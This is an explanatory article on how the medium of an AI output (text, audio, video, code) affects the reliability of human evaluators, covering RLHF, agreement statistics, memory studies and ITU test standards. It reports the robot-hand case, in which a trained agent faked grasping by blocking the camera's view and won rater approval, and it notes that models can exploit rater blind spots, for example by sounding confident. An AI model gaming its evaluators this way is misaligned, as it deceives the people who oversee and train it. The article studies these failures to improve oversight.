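# How the medium of an output affects the reliability of human oversight

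## Human evaluators, output media and how reliability is measured

Human oversight of an AI system depends on evaluators, or raters, who examine and judge the system's outputs. Developers use these judgments to train models, to test them and to decide whether an output is fit for use. An output's medium is the form in which it reaches the evaluator (text, image, audio, video or code). Some media make the evidence easier to examine than others. A reader can easily reread a doubtful sentence, for example, while a listener must remember a doubtful passage of speech or replay it. Such differences probably affect how often evaluators make mistakes, but researchers disagree about the size of the effect and even about its direction.

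Today's standard method of training AI on human judgments took shape in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips. The agents did not receive the score from the game or simulator. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, each lasting one to two seconds. They could prefer one clip, call the pair equal, or say they could not compare the two. Answers took three to five seconds on average, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

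With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, rating time rose roughly linearly with clip length, and Christiano and colleagues tried to pick the shortest clips for which this held. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. Single still frames did much worse than clips on the robotics tasks. In the Atari game Qbert, the system never got past the first level with real human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

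The best-known failure from this project involved a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. According to OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Raters approved, and training reinforced the behavior. The researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as a case of partial observability, because the evaluators saw a flat rendering of a three-dimensional scene that lacked the information they needed. They add that limits on time, attention or care can have the same effect even when all the information is there. Much of the dispute about media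 concerns this second possibility, as when an evaluator misses a detail that flashes past in a video. Watching the video again could reveal that detail, but more viewing would not have supplied the depth missing from the robot clips.

The method behind these experiments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps. People compare or rate outputs; a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments; and the main model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In the 2017 version, if R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the predicted probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is

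p = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Christiano and colleagues then allowed for human error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This turns p into 0.9p + 0.05, so even the most lopsided pair has a 5% chance of a wrong answer. They did not measure this rate, and they applied it equally to every pair of clips. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that RLHF has since become one of a larger set of training techniques, used mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to specify. It has also spread across media. Image generators such as Midjourney show users several pictures and learn from which one they choose, and *VA-Judger* (2026) extends reward models to video with sound.

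RLHF is only as good as its evaluators, which leads to the problem of scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) asks how a small amount of scarce human attention can guide a large amount of training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses on supervising systems that may be better than people at the task. It describes a test design called sandwiching, which uses a model that is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result. The volume of AI output may be a more immediate problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI writes 75% or more of the new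 code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and argues that quantity could overwhelm human review long before AI produces work that experts cannot follow. It reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Developers do increasingly use AI to oversee AI, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, 2026) warns that human operators may struggle to verify this oversight.

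### What each medium lets an evaluator do

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Clark and Brennan listed eight constraints that a medium can place on two people in conversation. One is reviewability, or whether either person can consult a message later. Letters, emails and recorded messages allow this, but speech fades quickly. Because the list was made for conversation, it doesn't cover whether an evaluator can execute an output. For finished AI outputs, four properties capture most of the practical differences between media.

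| Medium | Does it stay in view? | Who sets the pace? | Can the evaluator jump back? | Can the evaluator run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes, until it scrolls off the screen | The evaluator | Yes, at a glance | No |
| Image | Yes, all at once | The evaluator | Yes, at a glance | No |
| Audio | No | The recording | Only by replaying | No |
| Video | One frame at a time | The recording, unless the evaluator pauses it | Only by replaying or scrubbing | No |
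| Code | Yes, until it scrolls off the screen | The evaluator | Yes, at a glance | Yes |

Audio and video play at a set pace, and an evaluator comparing two clips has to remember at least one of them. Code can be read at any pace, like an essay, but evaluators mostly care about its behavior, which the text shows only indirectly. Running the program gives evidence that no other medium offers, though only about the inputs that were tried.

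These entries describe typical conditions, which can change with the output's size or the software used to view it. A pause button lets a viewer examine a video as a series of still images. A code change of 40,000 lines stays available to the reviewer, but can't all be seen at once. In an experiment, the researcher sets these conditions. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate the same chatbot responses either as text or as synthetic speech. Listeners had to play each clip to the end the first time, without skipping or scrubbing, and could then replay it as often as they liked. If a study allowed only one hearing, ratings would depend much more on memory, and the results would partly reflect that rule rather than the effect of sound itself.

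How hard a medium is for the evaluator depends on what the output contains and what the evaluator has to decide about it, so the four properties don't rank the media in a fixed order of difficulty. Clark and Brennan, for example, considered listening generally easier than reading, but they thought complicated instructions and abstract arguments might be easier to read than to hear.

### Detecting fakes, rating quality and judging correctness

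Studies give evaluators at least three different kinds of task, and discussions of reliability often mix them up. In a detection task, the evaluator says whether an output is real or AI-generated, such as whether a voice belongs to a person or a synthesizer. In a quality rating, the evaluator says how good an output is, or which of two is better. In a correctness judgment, the evaluator says whether the output is right, such as whether a summary matches the article, a program does its job, or a robot hand is holding the object.

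The tasks differ in where the right answer comes from. In detection, the experimenters know which items a machine made, so scoring is easy. Questions about correctness also have right answers, but finding them may take an expert, a set of software tests or a measurement. Judgments of quality can often be checked only against other people's opinions.

Success at detecting AI-generated output is only indirect evidence about correctness. A listener who recognizes a synthetic voice by an odd pause learns nothing about whether the drug dose it reads out is right. In most oversight work, the evaluator also already knows that the output came from an AI system. Detection studies are still of some use because they show how well people notice small irregularities in a given medium. A viewer who misses lips moving out of time with speech may well miss other brief visual errors. But the studies don't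 show how well people catch errors that produce no visible or audible irregularity, such as a false claim in a clear voice or a wrong formula in tidy code.

People can also rate an answer highly when it is wrong. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in training data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives, which may all be wrong too. Casper and colleagues warn that a model trained on approval can exploit any gap between what is good and what people rate as good, for example by sounding confident when it is mistaken. The medium can widen this gap. When Broukhim and colleagues asked listeners to rate sound quality separately, clips that sounded better also received higher ratings for the response itself. The effects of order and length that the study was testing remained after correcting for sound quality, but the finding shows that listeners' impressions of a recording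 can influence how they judge its content.

### Agreement, accuracy and false acceptance

Agreement is how often, or how closely, evaluators match one another. Broukhim and colleagues collected figures from earlier preference studies, which reported agreement of 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for helpful and harmless chatbot answers, and 60% for music. The studies differed in much besides medium, and the researchers warn against comparing the figures directly. Raw percentages also include agreement that would occur by chance. Two people who choose between two options by tossing coins would agree about half the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts chance agreement and divides the result by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If chance agreement is 50%, an agreement of 75% becomes (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, and an agreement of 60% becomes 0.20.

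Accuracy is how often judgments match a known right answer. If evaluators make mistakes independently, their agreement can be calculated from their accuracy. For example, two people who are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. But accuracy can't be calculated from agreement alone, because two people who are each wrong 90% of the time also agree on 82% of questions. And when the output misleads evaluators, as the robot hand did, their mistakes are no longer independent, and agreement can approach 100% while accuracy approaches zero.

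Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most for oversight. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and an evaluator approves everything. Accuracy is 95%, but the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong or fake outputs that the evaluator accepts as right or real, is 100%. This rate is called the false positive rate in some papers, where "this is real" is the positive answer. In others, "this is fake" is the positive answer, and the same term means the share of genuine items that the evaluator wrongly rejects, so anyone comparing studies has to check which convention each one uses.

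### Sensitivity (d′)

A suspicious evaluator catches more fakes than a trusting one, and also rejects more genuine items. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime," separates the ability to tell the two apart from this general leaning. The idea comes from signal detection theory. Each item produces some degree of suspicion in the evaluator. Fakes produce more on average, though the two ranges overlap, and the evaluator flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, on the assumption that both ranges follow bell curves of equal width. The formula is

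d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where a hit is a fake that the evaluator flags, a false alarm is a genuine item that the evaluator flags, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. An evaluator who flags 80% of fakes and 20% of genuine items has z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.20) = −0.84, so d′ = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A value of zero would mean no ability to distinguish them at all.

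A more trusting evaluator might flag only 50% of fakes and 5% of genuine items. The calculation is then z(0.50) − z(0.05) = 0 + 1.64 = 1.64.

| | Suspicious evaluator | Trusting evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged (hits) | 80% | 50% |
| Genuine items flagged (false alarms) | 20% | 5% |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 50% |
| Accuracy, with equal numbers of each | 80% | 72.5% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.64 |

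The two people distinguish real from fake almost equally well, yet one accepts two and a half times as many fakes. If evaluators accepted more fake videos than fake images, the false acceptance rates alone would not show whether video was harder to judge or whether people trusted it more.

Measured accuracy also depends on how a test presents its items. An unbiased evaluator with a d′ of 1.68 is right 80% of the time when judging items one at a time. The same person should be right about 88% of the time when shown a fake and a genuine item together and asked to pick the fake, because the comparison supplies more evidence. Accuracy on paired images therefore can't be compared directly with accuracy on single audio clips.

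### Intraclass correlation and the number of raters

Many evaluators give scores, say from 1 to 100, instead of yes-or-no answers. The usual measure of their reliability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the items and not from the raters or from noise. In symbols,

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(noise)),

where V stands for variance. If the items contribute 4 units of variance, differences in the raters' general generosity 1 unit and noise 5 units, the ICC is 4/10 = 0.40. A variant that measures only consistency leaves out the rater term and gives 4/9 = 0.44. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise calculating both, since a consistency figure clearly above the other one reveals that some raters score systematically higher than others.

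A widely used guideline by Koo and Li, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* applies to clinical measurements, treats an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. The ICC depends on the items as well as the raters, so these bands need some care. If the same raters with the same noise judged a more uniform set of outputs, with an item variance of 1 instead of 4, the ICC would drop from 0.40 to about 0.14. Listeners rating very similar audio clips can therefore get a lower ICC than readers rating more varied texts, even if their ratings are equally noisy.

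Averaging over several people improves reliability, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

Broukhim and colleagues found a single-rater ICC of about 0.31 for audio, which is poor by the guideline. With nine raters the formula gives (9 × 0.31) / (1 + 8 × 0.31) = 2.79 / 3.48 = 0.80, in line with the 0.806 they report for an average of 9.2 raters per clip. Three raters would reach 0.57 and four would reach 0.64. Doubling the number of raters from nine to 18 would raise the ICC only to 0.89.

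The formula works because averaging cancels out independent errors, but it doesn't remove errors that all the raters share. Nine contractors watching the robot hand from the same camera could give highly consistent scores while all missing the gap between the fingers and the object, and nine more watching from that camera would miss it too.

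## The view that sound and video strain the evaluator's memory

According to one of the main views about media and rater error, sequential media (those that play at their own pace, such as audio and video) are harder to judge because evaluators have to compare them from memory. On this view, even a careful evaluator with excellent hearing will make extra mistakes, because they can no longer hear or see some of the evidence when they decide.

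### A model of comparison from memory

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that two outputs differ in quality by an amount Δ. The evaluator perceives the quality of each one with some random error, which has variance s². While the second output plays, the evaluator's memory of the first drifts, and this adds more random error with variance m². The variances of independent errors add up, so the difference that the evaluator perceives has an average of Δ and a variance of 2s² + m². An evaluator who picks whichever output seems better is right with probability

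P = Φ(Δ / √(2s² + m²)),

where Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a point.

With Δ = 2 and s² = 1, an evaluator who can keep both outputs in view has m² = 0 and is right Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 92% of the time. If memory adds noise of m² = 4, accuracy drops to Φ(2/√6) = Φ(0.82) ≈ 79%. The error rate rises from 8% to 21%, although the outputs and the evaluator's senses are unchanged.

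| True difference (Δ) | Accuracy with no memory noise (m² = 0) | Accuracy with memory noise (m² = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (slight) | 64% | 58% |
| 2 (moderate) | 92% | 79% |
| 4 (large) | 99.8% | 95% |

Memory noise lowers accuracy by the most percentage points when the difference between outputs is moderate. Evaluators do badly on near-identical outputs anyway, and they notice most large differences even from memory. But memory noise raises the error rate on large differences from roughly 1 in 400 to 1 in 20, which would matter to a developer collecting many thousands of comparisons.

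The size of m² depends on more than the medium. A reader comparing two ten-page reports also relies on memory, because the reports don't fit on a screen together, while two short silent videos can play side by side. The claim is that m² is usually larger for sound and video, and only experiments can show by how much.

Durlach and Braida's 1969 theory of how people judge the intensity of sounds is an influential source of the idea that memory adds noise of its own. It describes two ways of remembering a sound. In trace mode, the listener keeps a direct impression of the sound, which is precise but fades within seconds. In context-coding mode, the listener remembers roughly where the sound stood among others, such as "near the loud end," which is vaguer but lasts longer. Braida, Lim and colleagues (1984) later worked out in more detail how listeners might code a sound relative to its context,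 in *Intensity perception. XIII. Perceptual anchor model of context-coding*. The m² in the simple model is closest to the fading of the trace. The model doesn't allow for a listener who switches to a description, after which accuracy might stop falling.

Early experiments on loudness suggest that this second kind of memory can be very durable. Pollack (1955) used the same reference sound on every trial and found only a small loss of precision when as much as 24 hours separated the two sounds. Berliner and Durlach (1973) found that longer gaps do make people less accurate when the reference changes each time. An evaluator who checks the same synthetic narrator every day may therefore have a much more stable standard to judge by than a contractor who hears a new pair of voices on every trial.

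### How well people remember sounds

Cohen, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) played people clips of complex, everyday sounds and later tested whether they could tell these clips from new ones. People recognized the sounds much less accurately than they recognized pictures, even when given help such as descriptions of the sounds. In a later study, Cohen and colleagues found that professional musicians also remembered sounds less well than images, so extensive practice at listening doesn't seem to remove the gap.

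In the brain-imaging study *A Functional MRI Paradigm for Efficient Mapping of Memory Encoding*, participants correctly recognized 57% of the sounds they had heard before and wrongly recognized 23% of new ones, compared with 63% and 15% for pictures. Average sensitivity (d′) was 0.99 for sounds and 1.48 for pictures. The memory test for sounds also took about twice as long, at 7.3 minutes compared with 3.9.

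A gap like this could have causes other than forgetting. Everyday sounds may be harder to tell apart than pictures. *A conceptual–perceptual distinctiveness processing account of the superior recognition memory of pictures* (Ahmad, Tremblay and colleagues, 2023) found an advantage for pictures even when the wrong options belonged to the same category as the studied item. It also discusses a proposal that people keep only the gist of a sound but more of the exact detail of a picture. If so, this would be a particular problem for evaluators, who often compare two versions of the same thing. For example, remembering that a clip contained a woman reading a weather forecast doesn't help an evaluator compare two clips that both contain one.

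*Achilles' Ear?* (Bigelow and Poremba, 2014) provides the clearest evidence that forgetting itself differs between the senses. The study tested 54 students on sounds, images and vibrations, which were first adjusted to be about equally easy to tell apart. On each trial, a student experienced a one-second stimulus, waited between one and 32 seconds, and then said whether a second stimulus was the same or different. The two tones were 1,000 and 1,018 hertz, about a third of a semitone apart. The images were two shades of red, and the vibrations came through a metal bar that the students held.

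After one second, accuracy was 90.3% for sound, 91.5% for vision and 89.7% for touch, and Bigelow and Poremba found no significant difference between the senses at gaps of one to four seconds. From eight seconds onwards, accuracy was clearly lower for sound. At 32 seconds, it was 61.8% for sound, 78.3% for vision and 78.8% for touch. Since guessing would give 50%, the students had lost most of their ability to compare the tones but kept much of their ability to compare the colors. The similar scores at short gaps make it unlikely that the tones were just harder to distinguish, and the researchers found no sign that students needed longer to get used to them.

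These gaps are well within the range of ordinary evaluation work. If an evaluator plays two 30-second readings of the same passage back to back, each word in the second reading comes about 30 seconds after its counterpart in the first. The evaluator also hears other speech in between, whereas the students had no other test sound to remember while they waited. On the other hand, speech has words and meanings that an evaluator can remember, and a pure tone doesn't.

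### Video may not share the problem

Bigelow and Poremba ran a second experiment with more natural material. Students heard five-second recordings such as a dog barking, watched five-second silent videos such as a scuba diver, and handled objects hidden in a box. They studied 60 items of each kind, then had to tell 30 of them from 30 new ones. A separate group had already shown that people could identify every item used in the memory test, which makes it less likely that the sounds were confusing.

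| When the test took place | Sounds | Silent videos |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 88.6% | 96.7% |
| Next day | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| One week later | 76.3% | 79.9% |

The difference was statistically significant on the same day and the next day but not after a week. People remembered the sounds fairly well in absolute terms, and far better than one might expect from a 32-second memory for tones. But telling a dog's bark from a doorbell is much easier than noticing which of two voices has a slight metallic ring.

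People remembered the videos much better than the sound recordings, although both unfolded over time and lasted equally long. This result is hard to explain if audio and video strain memory because both are sequential. *Long-term memory representations for audio-visual scenes* describes experiments in which people recognized short film excerpts more accurately than still images taken from them, including after four weeks. The disadvantage in these studies seems to come mainly from sound, so an argument that video strains memory needs a different explanation, such as details that pass too quickly or clips that are too long to keep in mind.

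Recognition is also easier than evaluation. A viewer may be certain of having seen a clip of a diver without knowing how many fingers the diver's glove had. Listeners miss details too. In *Change deafness for real spatialized environmental scenes*, Gaston, Dickerson and colleagues (2017) studied how people miss changes between complex scenes made up of several sounds. They describe this as the counterpart of change blindness, the well-documented failure to notice visual changes. Complexity can therefore make it hard to compare two scenes, whether people see them or hear them.

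### Evidence that the senses forget at similar rates

*Auditory Short-Term Memory Behaves Like Visual Short-Term Memory* (Visscher, Kaplan and colleagues, 2007) argues that many earlier comparisons of memory for sounds and images were unfair because the two differed in complexity or meaning. The researchers used artificial sounds whose mix of frequencies rose and fell in waves, and striped visual patterns, still or moving. The brain's early processing of these sounds and patterns is similar, and neither is easy to put into words. The researchers also adjusted the stimuli to each participant's ability to tell them apart.

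Participants saw or heard between one and four items, then decided whether a final item matched any of them. Accuracy fell as the list grew longer, and the decline did not differ significantly between the senses. Over gaps of up to 9.7 seconds, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points for both senses. In this part of the experiment, participants averaged 77% correct with sounds, 66% with moving patterns and 62% with still ones. Visscher and colleagues take the higher scores to mean that the sounds were easier to distinguish, so they aren't evidence that memory is better for sounds.

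The conflict with Bigelow and Poremba is smaller than it first appears, because most of the gap they found was at delays of 16 and 32 seconds, which the earlier experiment didn't test. Both studies tested delays of around eight to ten seconds, where Bigelow and Poremba found a clear disadvantage for sound and the earlier experiment found at most a borderline difference in how quickly accuracy fell. The choice of stimuli may explain this, since one pair of nearly identical tones is a narrow sample of what people listen to. For clips of a few seconds, neither study gives much reason to expect memory to make judgments of sound worse.

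Another experiment by Visscher and colleagues, using only sounds, points to a source of error besides fading. People were more likely to say they had heard a sound before if it resembled several sounds on the list, even when its closest match was no closer. Earlier work had found the same with images. An evaluator who hears eight similar synthetic voices in a row could plausibly attribute one voice's flaw to another, even if the clips are played close together.

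### Learning from spoken and written explanations

Evaluators often have to follow an argument or a set of instructions, which takes more than remembering a tone. Research on teaching is closer to this kind of work. It has found that people learn less when information disappears before they have had time to process it, which is called the transient information effect. Cognitive load theory explains this by the limits of working memory, which holds what people are currently thinking about and can keep only a little new information for a short time. A listener has to keep each sentence in mind while taking in the next one.

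In *Cognitive load theory, modality of presentation and the transient information effect*, Leahy and Sweller (2011) taught primary school pupils to read a temperature graph. In an experiment with 24 pupils, those who read the explanations did better than those who heard them, but in another with 64 pupils and shorter explanations, the listeners did better. Hearing an explanation leaves the eyes free to study the graph, which seems to help as long as there isn't too much to remember.

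The same researchers looked at this reversal more closely in *Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information* (2015), with teenage boys learning to read contour maps. All the lessons lasted 663 seconds and covered the same content, but the "long" version presented about 52 words per slide and the "short" version far fewer. Some groups heard the explanations and others read them, but the formulas stayed on screen for everyone. The slides advanced automatically. Afterwards the boys took a test scored out of 10.

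| Experiment | Words per slide | Heard the text | Read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (71 students) | About 52 | 2.57 | 5.05 |
| 1 | About 15 | 5.55 | 5.50 |
| 2 (100 students) | About 52 | 4.08 | 5.18 |
| 2 | About 13 | 7.53 | 5.52 |

With long passages, listeners scored about half as much as readers in Experiment 1. Listeners also scored lower in Experiment 2, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Leahy and Sweller suggest that the students in Experiment 2 coped better because they were further through the school year and came from a school with higher results. With the shortest passages, listeners did significantly better than readers.

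The results don't show where "long" begins. Cutting the average from 15 to 13 words seems to have changed the result from a tie to a clear advantage for listening, but the two experiments also took place in different schools. The groups were also small, with only 14 students hearing the long version in Experiment 1. The general pattern is more believable than any specific threshold, partly because it matches the 2011 results.

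Breaking speech into pieces doesn't always help listeners. Singh, Marcus and Ayres (2016), in *Strategies to reduce the negative effects of spoken explanatory text*, ran two experiments in which 125 students learned about commerce. Students who read the text did better than those who heard it on questions that required combining information from different parts of the lesson. Pauses between sections of speech didn't bring the expected improvement. Evaluators must combine information in the same way to find many errors. If a podcast gives one date in its second minute and a contradictory date in its ninth, neither sentence is faulty by itself, and a listener can only catch the problem by connecting the two.

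The evidence for video is again less consistent. In *Reducing the transience effect of animations*, 103 ten-year-olds learned to tie complicated nautical knots from either a video of hand movements or still pictures. Making the animations less transient did not always improve the children's performance. When people are learning a movement, the benefit of seeing it performed may outweigh the drawback that each moment of the video soon disappears.

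The effect remains a standard part of cognitive load theory. Chen, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *The Relationship Between Cognitive Offloading and the Transient Information Effect*, treat it as established, though one of the four authors, Sweller, helped develop both the theory and the effect. They expect it mainly when the material has many parts that people must consider together and the learner is a novice. Their example is the equation (a + b)/c = d, with the instruction to solve for a. A beginner who only heard this might find it unintelligible, but an experienced mathematician can hold the whole problem in mind as a single familiar pattern. By the same reasoning, a specialist should have less trouble checking a spoken technical answer than a non-specialist contractor would.

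### Judging a long clip as a whole

An evaluator who gives one overall score to a clip lasting several minutes has to combine many moments, some of which they remember better than others. A recency effect is the extra weight people give to what they saw or heard last. In the experiments by Visscher and colleagues, people recognized the last item of a list more often than earlier ones. This effect was slightly stronger with sound, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant. Bigelow and Poremba note a similar pattern in research on lists of words and digits. People who recall a list immediately usually do better if they heard it, mostly because they remember its last few items well. If they have to wait, those who saw the list do better.

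The peak-end effect is a related tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its ending. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's 1993 study, viewers rated their feelings during pleasant and unpleasant film clips and then evaluated each clip as a whole. Their overall evaluations resembled an average of their feelings at a few moments, and the clip's length made little difference. These viewers were judging how the clips made them feel, not the quality of an output. In *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*, Hands and Avons (2001) studied a task closer to evaluating outputs and reported both a recency effect and a similar disregard for duration.

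Suppose two five-minute videos each have four good minutes that deserve 8 out of 10 and one bad minute that deserves 3, so both average 7. An evaluator who instead averages the worst minute and the last one would give (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5 to a video with the bad minute at the start, but 3 to a video with the bad minute at the end. Training on such ratings would reward a model for improving its endings much more than for fixing several mediocre minutes in the middle. The memory-noise model doesn't capture this problem, because the error isn't random and many evaluators could make it in the same direction. In paired comparisons, recency could also favor whichever clip comes second.

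Text can cause the same problems. Someone who reads a long report once and scores it from memory may also give too much weight to the conclusion. But readers can skim the middle again before deciding, while viewers have to find the right place and play it.

### Replay and other ways around forgetting

The main reason to doubt that these results apply to AI oversight is that evaluators can usually replay a clip. Participants in the memory experiments could not. In the contour-map lessons, the slides advanced automatically, and the test came after the lesson ended. Evaluators generally still have the output available when they choose a score, so the laboratory results are close to a worst case.

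The simple model shows roughly how much replay could help. With s² = 1 and m² = 4, one comparison has a variance of 6. If the evaluator plays both clips three times, forms a fresh impression of the difference each time and averages the three, the variance drops to 6/3 = 2. That is the same as a single comparison with no memory noise, so accuracy returns to 92%. This assumes that the errors are independent, but an evaluator who mishears a word once may well mishear it again. Replay also takes time. Three passes take one minute for a pair of ten-second clips and an hour for a pair of ten-minute recordings, so paid evaluators with a quota may not use a replay button much.

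Replaying only the doubtful passage takes less time, as does switching between short excerpts, a common technique in formal listening tests. Both work best when the evaluator knows where to look. A listener who suspects a mispronounced name can go back to it in a few seconds. The contradiction between two dates in the podcast is harder to catch, because a listener who has forgotten the first date has no reason to go back to it.

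Notes can help with errors like this. Chen and colleagues discuss cognitive offloading, in which people reduce the demands on their memory by storing information outside their heads. They cite an experiment by Burnett and Richmond (2024) in which both younger and older adults remembered health information better if they could take notes while learning it. An evaluator who writes down each date, dose or name as it comes up turns part of the recording into text. But the notes preserve only what the evaluator thought worth writing down, and they are little use for a faint buzz or an unnatural tone of voice.

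There is little evidence on the effect of replay. Chen and colleagues report that little research has examined how the transient information effect changes when learners have control, and they suggest that future studies give people playback controls and let them rewatch material. Until someone runs such experiments on evaluation tasks, the memory argument is most convincing for long recordings that evaluators hear once, especially when finding an error requires comparing distant parts. It is much weaker for clips of a few seconds, such as the one- to two-second videos that Christiano and colleagues used to train simulated robots.

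## The view that good test design makes up for the medium

Engineers who test telephone lines, broadcasting equipment and audio compression have relied on human listeners and viewers for decades. They accept that people forget and get tired, so they try to design tests in which this does little harm. On this view, errors in judging sound and video come largely from poor test conditions, and a panel of listeners can measure quality reliably if the test is good. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes the main standards for these tests, most of which cover quality ratings, specifically ratings of how much a system has damaged a signal.

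### One trial of a MUSHRA test

The best-known listening test for clearly audible flaws is MUSHRA, short for "multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor." Its current rules, BS.1534-3, appear in ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). An engineer who wanted to compare eight ways of compressing music would run the test roughly as follows.

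1. A few expert listeners choose excerpts that are difficult to compress, because easy material could make all eight systems sound alike. Each excerpt should last about 10 seconds and preferably no more than 12. This limits fatigue. It also reduces the recency effect and its counterpart, the primacy effect, which gives extra weight to the start of a clip.
2. Each listener attends a training session, which is mandatory, and hears the full range of flaws in advance. Otherwise, listeners would still be working out what counts as "bad" when they gave their first scores.
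3. In each trial, the listener sees 12 buttons. One plays the original recording and has the label "reference," so nobody has to remember how the original sounded. The other 11 play the eight compressed versions, an unlabelled copy of the original (the hidden reference) and two deliberately damaged copies (the anchors), all in disguise. The low anchor lacks all sound above 3.5 kilohertz, which makes it very muffled, and the mid anchor lacks everything above 7 kilohertz. They help listeners use the scale consistently.
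4. The listener switches between versions almost instantly, in any order and as often as they like, and can loop a passage as short as half a second. Hearing the same note in two versions within a moment leaves little time to forget. In the memory-noise model, this brings m² close to zero.
5. The listener scores every version from 0 to 100 on a scale with five equal bands, from "bad" to "excellent." ITU advises asking only one question per trial, because several at once can confuse people. It also suggests that only the slider for the version now playing should work, since listeners sometimes score the wrong one.
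6. After the test, the engineer excludes any listener who scored the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the excerpts. If there were 20 excerpts, the fourth such score would disqualify the listener. The same limit applies to scoring the mid anchor above 90, unless more than a quarter of the panel did so, in which case the filter probably did little damage to that excerpt.

Both exclusion rules are necessary because they catch opposite kinds of error. The hidden reference rule excludes listeners who imagine flaws everywhere, but a listener who gives everything 100 would pass it, and only the mid anchor rule would exclude them.

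The test also relies on averaging over a panel. The ITU says data from 20 experienced listeners are often enough for a tightly controlled MUSHRA test. A single evaluator approving outputs could use the switching and the reference, but not the averaging.

### Screening out guesswork when flaws are tiny

A different standard, BS.1116-3, covers flaws so slight that many people can't hear them. ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) explicitly cites the memory problem as a reason for the design: "long- and medium-term aural memory is unreliable," so the test should rely only on short-term memory. The listener can switch freely between three versions, A, B and C. A is always the original. Either B or C is also the original, and the other has passed through the system under test. The listener grades B and C from 1.0 ("very annoying") to 5.0 ("imperceptible")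 and must give exactly one of them a 5.0, which forces a best guess about which is the original.

These paired grades make it possible to check whether a listener hears the flaws at all. For each trial, the engineer subtracts the grade of the hidden original from the grade of the processed version. Someone who guesses will be wrong about as often as right, so the differences should average about zero. Someone who hears the flaws will have a negative average. Suppose that a listener's differences over 12 trials average −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test statistic is

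t = −0.3 / (0.5 / √12) = −2.08.

With 12 trials, a listener who was guessing would get a t below about −1.80 less than 5% of the time, so the engineer keeps this listener's data. A listener with an average of −0.1 and the same spread would have a t of −0.69, and the engineer could discard their data.

The ITU allows this kind of exclusion but says that excluding listeners in tests of small impairments because they disagree with the average is never justifiable. Most preference data for AI training have no hidden original, so comparison with other raters' opinions may be the only available check. Removing the raters who disagree would then raise agreement even if they were the only ones who noticed a flaw.

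### Pictures and video

The equivalent standard for television is BT.500, ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), now in its fifteenth revision. It calls for at least 15 observers in a formal test. Testers usually check the observers' eyesight and color vision first. In one of its methods, the double-stimulus impairment scale, viewers see the original for 10 seconds, a gray screen for three seconds and the processed version for 10 seconds. They then have five to 11 seconds to grade the damage. The cycle can run twice if the flaws are very small or the pictures move.

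Viewers in this method compare the second clip with their memory of the first, which they need to remember for only a few seconds. According to the ITU, experience suggests that showing each clip for more than 10 seconds does not help viewers grade it. Another method in BT.500 is closer to MUSHRA because it lets viewers switch between the two versions until they have formed an opinion of each. Engineers therefore test video much as they test sound, with short clips and an original for comparison.

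### Speech tests with online workers

A quiet listening room with trained experts is expensive, and most AI developers use remote contractors. ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), known as P.808, adapts speech tests for people working at home on their own equipment. In its basic method, listeners rate each clip on a five-point scale without hearing an original for comparison. The average of these ratings is the mean opinion score (MOS). ITU (2021) presents the approach as a complement to laboratory tests.

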